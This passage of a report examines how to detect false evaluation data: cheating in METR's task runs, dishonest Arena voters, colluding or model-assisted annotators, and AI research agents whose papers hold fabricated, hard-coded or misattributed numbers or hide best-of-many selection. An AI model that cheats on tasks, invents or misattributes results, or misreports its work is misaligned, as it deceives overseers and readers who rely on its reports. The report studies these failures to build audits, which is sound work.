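| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. They differ this much partly because the curve depends heavily on a few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would have taken a person eight hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

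Counting cheating as failure is the most cautious of the three choices, but the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours could still be wrong. It would be too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, and too high if METR missed any cheating.

The log in such a case is genuine, because the model submitted those solutions and the software accepted them. Checks on times, token counts and totals would find nothing wrong. Person-fit statistics might flag a model that cheats only on long tasks and fails shorter ones, but a model that cheats on tasks of every length would look more capable. An auditor has to read what the model did, which requires a log that stores every step.

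### Comparing evaluators with one another

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare a model with its own past or with a population of other models, and Gao and colleagues compare a service with a trusted copy. Neither study compares evaluators with one another, the way central statistical monitoring compares hospitals, so their results don't show how often such a comparison would detect a dishonest evaluator or wrongly flag an honest one. The formulas used to compare hospitals would also work for evaluators, but several of their assumptions would not hold.

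Few models get even the six independent evaluations on one benchmark that the mixed-effects test needs at the 5% level. Treating models rather than evaluators as the sources gives a larger sample, but the benchmark is supposed to measure differences between models. If a new version scores far above its predecessor, the score may be fraudulent or the model may just be better.

Models also make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. When two models in the MMStar audit were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% after shuffling. Shared wrong answers are a classic sign of copying in exams. Suppose two models both got the same 100 questions wrong, and their logs show the same wrong answer on 70. A test that expected 27 matches would put the result nearly ten standard deviations above chance, but that much agreement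 is normal between genuine logs. The auditor would need to compare the two logs with those from other pairs of similar models.

Some of these problems would shrink if evaluators agreed to run the same items on the same dated version of a model, with the same settings. Item difficulty and model version would then affect everyone equally, and any remaining differences between logs would come from chance or the evaluators. To measure the error rates of detection, researchers could copy the design of the Japanese cancer study. One team would alter some of the evaluators' logs, and a second team would try to identify the altered logs without being told which they were.

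## Votes and ratings given by people

Few AI models have enough independent evaluators to compare the evaluators with one another. Public leaderboards have tens of thousands of voters, but most cast only a few votes each. On Chatbot Arena, the most popular of these leaderboards, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before the site reveals their names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users by January 2024, or about 2.7 per user.

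The platform, now called Arena, converts the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score such that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

This is the curve from item response theory, with an opponent in place of a test item.

Developers also train models on human preferences. Arena (2026) describes an image model that the company trained partly on 5 million of its users' votes. The model then reached second place on Arena's own leaderboard. A dishonest vote can therefore distort both the ranking and the training data.

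### A test for anomalous voters

Chiang and colleagues check whether a voter chooses differently from earlier voters who saw the same two models. They record a vote as 1 if the second model of the pair won and 0 if the first did. Each new vote gets a p-value:

p = (1 + earlier votes on this pair at least as high as the new one)/(1 + all earlier votes on this pair)

If the new vote comes from the same process as the earlier ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

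Fisher's method combines a voter's p-values with the same formula as the earlier check for overly similar treatment groups, but with p in place of 1 − p:

M = −2 × sum of ln(p)

After j votes, the test compares M with a chi-square distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. Checking after every vote would make it more likely that an honest voter is flagged by chance. Chiang and colleagues therefore check only five times, at random points in the first 100 votes so that voters cannot plan around the checks. They also divide the significance level by five, so an overall level of 10% becomes 2% per check.

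The table follows an invented voter through five votes, each on a pair with 999 earlier votes.

| Vote | Earlier votes for the second model | Voter's choice | p | −2 ln(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | Second | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 99 | Second | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 299 | First | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 199 | Second | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 49 | Second | 0.05 | 6.0 |

M is 17.6, which gives a p-value of 0.06 with 10 degrees of freedom. M would have to reach 21.2 for the voter to be flagged, so the voter passes despite choosing the unpopular model four times out of five.

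An honest voter would reach such a high M only about once in 6,700 times (0.15 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00015). The test is lenient because Fisher's method assumes that each p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a win-or-lose vote allows only two values. An honest voter's M therefore grows by at most 0.74 per vote on average, while the chi-square distribution's mean grows by 2. On pairs where the second model wins 20% of the time, someone who chose it every time would need 15 votes to be flagged, although an exact calculation would reach the 2% level after three.

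With win-or-lose votes, the formula can also flag only votes for the second model. A vote for the first always gets a p-value of 1, even if nearly everyone else preferred the second. To catch odd votes for the first model, the platform would have to rerun the test with the order of each pair reversed.

### Results on 50 labelled users

Chiang and colleagues tried the test at the 10% level on 25 users whose prompts were meaningless or highly repetitive, such as "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each.

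| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

The method flagged 13 of the 25 anomalous test users (52% sensitivity) and one of the 25 normal users (96% specificity). With so few anomalous users, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 31% to 72%. Chiang and colleagues report a "90% true positive" rate and a true negative rate of 60 to 70%, but those figures match the share of flags that were correct (13 of 14) and the share of unflagged users who were normal (24 of 36). Both shares depend on half the test users being anomalous. If 1% of users were anomalous, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

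The labels were based on the users' prompts, not their votes. Someone who types "hi" a hundred times may vote carelessly but isn't necessarily promoting a model, so the experiment is weak evidence about dishonest voters. The users the test missed had behaved normally part of the time.

The normal users also had far longer histories than most people on the site. A user with three votes has only about a 14% chance of reaching any of the five random checks. Chiang and colleagues suggest a more rigorous basis for the test, e-values, which measure evidence and remain valid however often the analyst looks at the data. The versions they tried were not sensitive enough.

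### When honest voters change

The test assumes that honest votes today resemble honest votes in the past. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) checked this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million Arena votes between pairs of models that had not changed. Voters can choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose over time among the same voters, so newcomers were not the only cause.

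A test that used the older votes as its reference would treat the rise in "both are bad" votes as an anomaly. An honest voter who cast 100 votes in 2024 would choose "both are bad" about 23 times, compared with the 15 or 16 expected from the older votes, a difference of about two standard deviations. Comparing voters with others from the same period avoids this problem. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes, those that favored one answer over the other, showed no trend, so old data is less likely to distort a test based on those votes.

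### How many dishonest votes change a ranking

For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and four universities added simulated dishonest votes to a copy of Arena's roughly 1.7 million historical votes.

| Simulated change in rank | Dishonest votes | Model's existing votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 14,514 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 20,071 |
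| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 77,509 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 47,703 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 2,443 |

The 696 votes that moved the second-placed model to the top were about 0.04% of the data. Casting them would have required around 45,000 prompts, because the platform chooses which models a visitor sees. The platform can therefore monitor the prompts as well as the votes. The researchers told the platform about the weakness in August 2024, and its operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

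Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, studied three models in the middle of the ranking, using a smaller set of 55,000 votes. When 10% of the votes dishonestly favoured one of these models, it rose by at least four places, and another rose by seven. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two of the three models by five places, one up and one down. Careless voters can therefore distort the ranking too, and Zhao and colleagues say that nobody knows how many there are. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, which made their ranks easier to move.

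Rankings can be even more fragile when the leading models are nearly tied. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that the top two models changed places when researchers at MIT and IBM removed 2 of 57,477 votes. In both votes the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and an AI judge rated both choices as atypical. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, and removing two random votes would almost never have this effect. A platform could use the same search to find the few votes that most need review.

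Dishonest votes spread over many voters may show up only in a model's totals. If a model normally gets 600 votes a week and wins 60% of them, 696 extra wins in one week would raise its win rate to 81%, nearly 16 standard errors above normal. If the same votes were spread over 20 weeks, its win rate would be only about one standard error above normal each week, but five above normal for the whole period. Testing the 20-week total works only if the model and its opponents have not changed.

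### Detection and deterrence

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a different test for individual voters. The test multiplies the probabilities of a voter's choices under normal behaviour, then simulates many honest voters to see how often chance produces a sequence at least as improbable. The simulation avoids the problem with Fisher's method. For the five votes in the earlier example, the test would give a p-value of about 0.00015 instead of 0.06. The researchers used a threshold of 0.01, which could still produce up to 900 false alarms among 90,000 honest voters.

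In simulations, the test could identify dishonest voters who voted randomly when the model they favoured was not involved. It failed when they cast those votes much like everyone else, because then only their votes involving the favoured model were unusual.

The researchers therefore considered a second defence, in which the platform adds random noise to the ratings it publishes. Anyone who imitates the public ranking then reproduces its errors. The platform can compare two explanations of a voter's choices with a likelihood ratio:

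ratio = probability of the votes under the published ratings/probability under the true ratings

Suppose 60% of people prefer model A to model B, but the published ratings imply 40%. Each vote for B then multiplies the likelihood ratio between the published ratings and people's actual preferences by 1.5, and each vote for A divides it by 1.5. A voter who followed the published ratings would need about 57 such votes, on average, to reach a ratio of 100. Adding more noise to the published ratings makes detection faster but the public ranking less accurate. In this example, the noise meant to protect the ranking has already put the two models in the wrong order.

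The researchers consider it nearly impossible to prevent manipulation completely, so they aim to make it expensive. Requiring a login raises the cost of each account, limiting votes per account raises the number of accounts needed, and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs) raises the cost of each action. However, people may ask different questions once they have to identify themselves, and a vote limit shortens every voter's history, which leaves less evidence for the tests above.

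The platform already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users when the researchers contacted it, and it was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April, Arena promises to keep its ranking code open, publish a record of changes in method and release part of the data. It lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes, and marks a score from before the model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Neither this policy nor a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes any check on voters. Arena may prefer to keep such checks secret, but it is unclear which ones it uses now. Outsiders can rerun the ranking on the released data, but they cannot judge how well Arena screens its voters.

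### Estimating raters' errors without an answer key

Paid annotators usually label more items than a leaderboard visitor does, and several often label the same item. The Dawid-Skene model uses this overlap to estimate how often each rater errs, even if nobody knows the right answers. It assumes that every item has a hidden true label and every rater has a table of probabilities, such as the chance of calling a harmful answer harmless. The software first treats the majority's label as true and estimates each rater's error rates against it. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

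A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Three raters answer yes-or-no questions, make their errors independently and are equally accurate on both kinds of item. If two of them have accuracies a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies.

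| | A and B agree | A and C agree | B and C agree | Estimated accuracy (A, B, C) | True accuracy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters | 82% | 58% | 58% | 90%, 90%, 60% | 90%, 90%, 60% |
| B copies C | 58% | 58% | 100% | 58%, 100%, 100% | 90%, 60%, 60% |

In the first row, the estimates are exactly right. In the second, B and C submit the same answers, and the estimates show them as perfect and A, the only good rater, as barely better than chance. The equations treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so colluding raters make honest ones look inaccurate. More raters help only if enough of them are independent. As with copying in exams, an analyst can look for pairs who gave the same wrong answers on items with a known answer.

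A rater's accuracy is hard to estimate from a short history, even without collusion. If a rater is 60% accurate, an estimate from ten items has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and this assumes the analyst knows the right answers.

### Gold questions and answers from language models

Gold questions are items with a known answer that the employer mixes in with the real work. If a worker must get at least 8 of 10 yes-or-no gold questions right, someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, while a careful worker with 90% accuracy fails about 7% of the time. With only three questions and no errors allowed, the guesser passes 12.5% of the time and the careful worker fails 27% of the time. Workers can also learn to recognise gold questions that appear too often.

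These questions do little to stop a worker who submits a language model's output. The model will probably answer them correctly, and its other answers will be fluent and consistent. If several workers use the same model, their answers will agree as if they had colluded, even if they don't know each other. Different models often make the same mistakes, as the MMStar audit found, so the answers of workers who use different models may not be independent either. The Dawid-Skene model could then rate these workers as more accurate than the people who did the work themselves.

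One possible check compares a worker's answers with those of a model the worker is likely to have used. In the Arena study, GPT-4 and human experts chose the same winner about 79% of the time. At that rate, an honest worker would match GPT-4 on every item in a set of 5 31% of the time, but in a set of 20 only about 1% of the time. The check therefore requires a fairly long history of answers. It also requires the right model, because a worker who uses a different one might match GPT-4 no more often than an honest worker does.

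Zhao and colleagues suggest asking annotators for written reasons and recording how they behave while they work. Asking for reasons may discourage careless voting, but a language model can write those too. Records of time and typing are harder to explain away when they show that someone submitted a long, polished answer seconds after opening the task. An employer could also estimate what share of the text in written answers came from a machine, as developers of training corpora do.

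### Honest disagreement

All of these tests can flag an honest person with unusual taste. If 20% of voters prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, a voter who always chooses short answers makes the minority choice every time. After 15 such votes, the Arena test could flag this voter just as it would flag someone promoting a poor model. The test treats each vote as a new draw from the whole population, even though all of a person's votes reflect the same taste. The beta-binomial model could allow for differences between voters, as it does for differences between hospitals.

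How much honest people disagree depends on the question. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to compare answers from GPT-4-Turbo with those from weaker models and to check the facts. Pairs of students agreed 79 to 90% of the time, and ordinary users agreed with the students 73 to 83% of the time. Zhao and colleagues chose open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, and recruited four committed students with unlimited time. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa never exceeded 0.27 across 20 combinations of model pair and criterion, and it was below zero in five of them. A filter that removed annotators for disagreeing could have removed any of these four students.

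Such a filter is particularly harmful to training data. The remaining labels are more consistent, which looks like better quality, but a model trained on them learns only the majority's preferences.

Showing voters the same pair again with the answers in the opposite order can separate those with honest minority preferences from those who vote carelessly. Someone who chooses at random will contradict the first choice about half the time, whereas someone who likes short answers will usually repeat it. Dishonest voters can be just as consistent, so the platform also has to check whether their choices favor the same model whatever it wrote. An honest preference for short answers should instead favor whichever model wrote the shorter one, but seeing this difference takes many votes on varied pairs. Zhao and colleagues similarly propose comparing the overall ranking of models that each user's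 votes imply, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better, but a user with only two or three votes has no such ranking to compare.

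## Results reported by AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model that writes and runs code, collects the results and drafts a paper about them. It can carry out nearly every step of a study, whereas a worker who submits a language model's answers automates only one. Some of the numbers in agents' papers are false. A reader who has only the paper, like a journal editor without the spreadsheet, can't check the numbers against the underlying data. But an agent usually leaves behind a working directory containing its code, logs and result files, so an auditor can often trace where a number came from.

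### How often agents report false results

One early estimate comes from MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research in which a language model judges the agents' work. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark's finding that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of inspected cases. That figure counts whole cases and combines fabricated results with invalid ones, so it does not show what share of the reported numbers agents made up.

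*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes what invented results can look like. Physicists at Peking University chose 30 published papers from 11 subfields and reproduced the results themselves to obtain reference data. Each agent received a paper and instructions, and had to write the simulation from scratch and save its output in files. Six combinations of model and agent software attempted every task three times, and a grading agent compared their output with the reference data. The best combination scored 78% for understanding the method but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. None of the six scored above 90% in every category on any task.

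In several tasks, Qiu and colleagues saw the agent write a plausible simulation that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. Instead of finding the fault, the agent filled the output files with values from a simplified formula, fixed numbers or hand-fitted curves, although the instructions had forbidden this. One task called for a standard simulation of interacting quantum particles. The code contained most of the required parts, but the scripts that produced the figures never used them. Those scripts computed exponential decay curves with decay constants that the agent had typed in, and several results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

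Qiu and colleagues mention "several tasks" in their analysis but give no rate. They suggest that agents drift from their instructions during long runs, which fits the sequence but would need a separate experiment to confirm. A statistical check might catch the crudest cases, because each value in an exact exponential decay is the same multiple of the one before, whereas a real simulation often departs from that pattern at the edges. However, a line of code that adds noise would hide the regularity, as it would for the invented circuit measurements that obeyed Ohm's law too well, so reading the plotting script is more reliable.

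In a third study, *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched for claims about computations that never took place. They gave language models 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. The models either worked in prose or wrote a function that the testing software ran afterwards, so any answer that claimed to report the output of a finished run described a run that had not happened. The researchers searched the stored responses of eight model configurations and found 26 possible false claims. Two automated annotators, who agreed on 25 of the 26, separated false claims from statements of intention and hand calculations. Two human experts then read the ten remaining responses in full and confirmed that all ten contained false claims.

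All ten confirmed cases came from smaller models, eight from two versions of ClimateGPT and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. Two repeated a fabrication from an earlier run of the same model on the same problem. With two protocols and three runs each, the 436 problems alone would produce about 21,000 responses, so confirmed cases are very rare. But the search could find only certain phrases and did not cover the models' reasoning traces, so ten is a minimum. The models were also answering textbook questions, a very different task from running a research project.

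The same study found a subtler error in a stronger model. One problem, about the spread of air pollution, required a particular published set of coefficients. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an answer that its code had actually produced, but it reported using the required set when the code contained a different one.

### Scoring a table's words and digits separately

Someone with only the finished paper cannot inspect the code or logs. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) used a five-step method to try to detect invented results from the published tables alone.

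1. The software makes two copies of each table. In the first, a placeholder replaces every number, which leaves a skeleton of titles, headings and row labels. The second keeps only the numbers and splits them into digits, so that 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4".
2. A language model that had no part in writing the paper scores how predictable each copy is. The score is the perplexity, exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.
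3. The software subtracts the skeleton's perplexity from that of the digits. If the difference is d, the mismatch is ln(1 + |d|), with the sign of d. For example, perplexities of 15 for the digits and 8 for the skeleton give a mismatch of ln 8, or about 2.1.
4. It adds the perplexity of each copy and of the complete table, the table's shape (such as the number of rows and columns), and simple statistics of its numbers.
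5. It takes the median of each feature over all tables in the paper. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then turns these medians into one score.

The mismatch is expected because a language model can easily imitate the headings of a scientific table but can less easily invent the uneven gains and odd trade-offs reflected in a real table's numbers. The fourth step uses simple statistics to look for traces of the same difference.

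| Average over tables | Human papers | Papers invented by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in which one number is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |
| Numbers equal to the table's most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% |
| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The first row measures arithmetic coherence. Real tables often list a baseline, a new result and the improvement, which should be consistent with the other two numbers. These numbers were consistent less often in the invented tables than in the real ones. The invented tables also had more repetition and smoother trends.

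Huang and colleagues collected 1,012 recent papers on language processing written by people and had GPT-4o write 976 fake ones. For each fake, they gave the model the abstracts of related papers and a template with result tables, and the model made up the values. Together, the papers contained 5,284 tables. They trained a random forest on 1,490 of these papers and tested it on 398 others. They also tested it on 203 human papers and 197 written by GPT-5.2, a newer model.

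| | GPT-4o papers | GPT-5.2 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.987 | 0.883 |
| Fake papers flagged | 93% (182 of 195) | 22% (43 of 197) |
| Human papers flagged | 5.4% | 5.4% |

At the chosen threshold, the method missed nearly four in five of the newer model's papers, even though the area under the curve fell only to 0.883. The area summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many honest authors. If one paper in 50 were fake and came from GPT-5.2, only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

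Three doctoral students in computer science tried to tell 25 real tables from 25 invented ones. Their area under the curve was 0.66, somewhat better than guessing. This supports the claim that the fakes looked realistic, but the comparison with the software is unequal because the students saw single tables out of context, while the software combined all tables in a paper and was trained on almost 1,500 labelled examples.

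### Fabrication or machine authorship

In this experiment, people wrote all the real papers and a language model wrote all the fake ones. The software could therefore have learned to recognise machine-made tables rather than invented results. To tell which it had learned, Huang and colleagues would also have needed real results written up by a language model and false results made up by a person.

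The performance of the individual features suggests that much of the method's accuracy came from recognizing machine style. In the GPT-4o test, the shape of the tables alone gave an area under the curve of 0.963. The mismatch between words and digits, which Huang and colleagues consider the central signal, gave only 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the language model used for scoring. The number of rows and columns has little to do with whether anyone ran an experiment. It probably reflects GPT-4o's habits and the template, which would also explain why the method weakened so much on a different model.

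Arithmetic coherence is more plausibly a sign that results were measured, because anyone who reports an improvement must calculate it from the other two numbers. But a model could do the subtraction for invented results, and an honest agent might leave out the column of improvements. Researchers could test the software directly by giving a language model genuine result files from finished experiments, asking it to write the tables, and counting how many the software flags. If it flagged most of them, it would be detecting AI writing rather than fabrication.

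Huang and colleagues also applied the software to 1,469 papers from a major language-processing conference in 2024 and 2025, and it flagged 17. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it should have flagged about 73 honest papers, so the rate was evidently lower for this set. Neither the flags nor their absence can be used to estimate how many papers were fake. Huang and colleagues recommend using the method only to choose papers for a person to check, and they warn against treating a flag as evidence of misconduct.

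### Real numbers in the wrong place

Researchers with access to an agent's working directory can check its reported numbers individually. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this for *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark in which each of nine agents wrote a follow-up to each of 15 scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, had examined the 135 submissions and passed only 21 for integrity.

Most of the judge's objections were that the paper did not match the work. The paper's description did not match the code on 52% of the criteria that tested this, and its numbers did not match the recorded results on 38% of the criteria that tested that. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repetitions, but the agent had run nine. Only 1% of the checks for values typed directly into the code found any. The pass rate also depends on the judge. On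 a sample of 30 submissions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 and the original judge passed six, although both found the OpenAI agents' work the cleanest.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 211 were reported results and 45 were settings or extraction errors. For 158 of the results, the annotators found an entry in the agent's files that gave the same value for the same quantity. Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 had values that appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, an error the researchers call misattribution. The other six values did not appear in the files. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported results were misattributed.

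| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| The error of the proposed method, 0.045 | The standard deviation in a different run |
| The proposed method's accuracy in preparing a quantum state, 0.9992 | The result of the method it was compared with |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A time of 1.57 seconds in a log |

Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them, so even these six do not prove fabrication.

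The last row of the table points to a weakness in the 81% figure. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so an invented value may match one of them by coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how easily this happens by shifting the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were certainly wrong. About 88% of these still matched something in the files. If an agent had made up all of its unsupported numbers, annotators might therefore have traced a similar share to a "wrong source". (The shifted values lay close to real ones, so they may have found matches more easily than freely invented numbers would.)

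The kind of match is better evidence than the number of matches. A value of 0.9992 that matches the competing method's result on the same measure is unlikely to be a coincidence, whereas the match for 1.57 seconds could easily be one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe only a few matches with unrelated lines, so misattribution is probably the main problem in this benchmark, but they do not count how often each kind of match occurred.

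Automatically searching the files for each number catches few of the unsupported ones. The search missed 87% of them in one sample and 95% in the other, because misattributed numbers are in the files by definition.

Plausibility checks fail for a related reason. The accuracy of 0.9992 came from a real simulation, so it has natural digits, a believable size and the usual number of decimal places, and moving it to another row changes none of these. GRIM would also miss the error, because one model's genuine score is still arithmetically possible under another model's name. Statcheck would recalculate the p-value from the wrong run's test statistic and find that it matches the reported one. A statistical check might detect a few misattributions, such as a standard deviation far too small to be a mean, or an improvement that no longer equals the difference between two columns. If the agent took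 every number in a row from the same wrong run, even that arithmetic would be correct.

### Tracing a number to its source

To verify such a number, an auditor has to establish its provenance, the documented chain linking it to the process that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that automates part of this by comparing the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files.

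The checker first finds every entry whose value rounds to the reported number. It ignores long lists of raw data, because a reported summary seldom comes from one. For each remaining entry, it calculates

score = shared words/√(words around the number × distinct words in both texts together)

Suppose the sentence in the paper has eight relevant words and the entry's label has five. If they share four, the two texts contain nine distinct words and the score is 4/√(8 × 9), or 0.47. If they share only one, the score is 0.10. The best entry must score at least 0.12.

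The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out the original. If the search for any decoy returns an entry that scores as high as the best entry for the real number, the match could easily be a coincidence, and the checker does not certify the number.

One paper gave 0.8749 bits as the entropy of half a chain of quantum particles. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The annotators had independently reached the same verdict as the checker on each number.

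The checker certified 85 of the 211 reported results, and annotators found support for 78 of those 85 (92%, confidence interval 84 to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling any numbers, so they could not have adjusted them to fit. They afterwards corrected a fault that made the checker count the agent's own finished paper as evidence, but on a fresh sample 27 of 29 certificates were right. The annotators belonged to the research team but did not see the checker's verdicts while they worked.

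The word score and the decoys protect against different errors. Without decoys, the checker would have certified 103 numbers, 95 of which had support. Adding decoys removed 17 correct certificates and only one wrong one. On numbers deliberately made wrong, however, decoys cut the share of false certificates from 19% to 1.3%. Decoys are therefore most useful against invented values, which were rare in the labelled sample.

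Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the annotators' evidence to Claude Opus 5.5. It recognised 95% of the supported numbers, far more than the checker, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. Among numbers not used to tune the methods, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were supported, so the two work better together than separately.

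### Why "not verified" does not mean false

In a typical paper from the fresh sample, the checker would certify only about 23% of the reported results. The table applies the rates from that sample to 100 results.

| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Not certified | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

More than half of the uncertified results had support. As a test for unsupported numbers, the checker would have a sensitivity of about 97% but a specificity of only about 33%. Before the check, a result has a 34% chance of being unsupported. That chance rises only to 43% if the checker doesn't issue a certificate, but falls to about 4% if it does.

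Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 supported numbers that the checker had failed to certify. For 13, the checker had found the right entry but the score was too low, often because the sentence contained several numbers. For six, neighbouring results matched the decoys equally well. For the other 18, a different entry scored higher, often a line in a log or an entry with a vague label. An agent could prevent many of these misses by labelling its results clearly and inserting them into the paper automatically.

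This affects comparisons between agents. On 99 of the submissions, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because in their labelled sample the checker recognised about the same share of supported numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol as for the other agents combined. The share was almost certainly higher for GPT-6 Astra. If 76% of its numbers received certificates and about nine in ten certificates were right, the checker must have recognised at least 70% of its supported numbers, roughly twice the usual rate. Clearer labels may explain part of the gap. The average for GPT-6 Astra is based on only four papers with 113 numbers in total.

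### Certified numbers that can still mislead

A certificate links a number to an entry in a file that the agent wrote. In the physics task where an agent used an exponential formula to fill its output, the checker could have certified the resulting numbers because they were in a result file under suitable labels. An auditor also has to check the code that wrote the file and a record that the code ran. That record is more trustworthy if software outside the agent's control keeps it.

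Selection can also make a correctly traced number misleading. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts from a published method and keeps modifying it, for up to 50 attempts, until its score beats the original. Suppose none of the modifications has a real effect and scores vary only by chance. If the original method's score is a fixed, typical value, the probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts beats it by two standard deviations is about 68%. The winning score would still be genuine, saved in the right file and described correctly.

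In InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise, AI agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection, if at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules. The judge in *Into the Unknown* seldom objected to selective reporting (5% of the relevant criteria), but that rate covers only what the judge noticed. To assess a best result, an auditor needs the scores of all the attempts, including those the agent left out of the paper. If the best of 50 scores is about as high as chance alone would produce, a new run of the winning version should score closer to the average.

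## Training corpora

A training corpus for a large language model can contain billions of documents, so even a very specific check produces too many flags to follow up. If a check wrongly flags one genuine document in a thousand, it will produce about a million false alarms in a corpus of a billion documents.

Comparing websites is also less sensitive than comparing hospitals in a trial, because websites differ so much for innocent reasons. If the natural spread between websites is 1 instead of the 0.3 in the earlier hospital example, a website that is off by 1 unit gets a z-score of about 1 instead of 3.2, and adding pages would barely raise it. One website may also supply millions of pages and another only one.

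Researchers have had more success with narrower questions, such as how much of a corpus is machine-generated, whether someone has planted examples in it, and whether it contains a particular benchmark's questions.

### The share of machine-written text

Machine-written text is a false record only if someone passes it off as human writing. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the text in peer reviews of conference submissions was machine-written. They did not try to identify which reviews contained it.

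1. They collected reviews from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a sample of human writing. They then gave a language model the papers and the reviewing instructions, and used its reviews as a sample of machine writing.
2. For every adjective except technical terms, they calculated how often it occurs in human writing, p, and in machine writing, q.
3. From these frequencies they calculated the probability of each sentence under human authorship, P, and under machine authorship, Q. P is the product of p for every adjective in the sentence and 1 − p for every adjective not in it. Q uses q in the same way.
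4. They looked for the machine-written share, α, that makes the whole collection most probable.

The fourth step maximises the log-likelihood

L(α) = sum over sentences of ln((1 − α)P + αQ)

Some adjectives are very informative. In the 2024 reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, a sentence was about 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and about 10 times as likely to contain "commendable".

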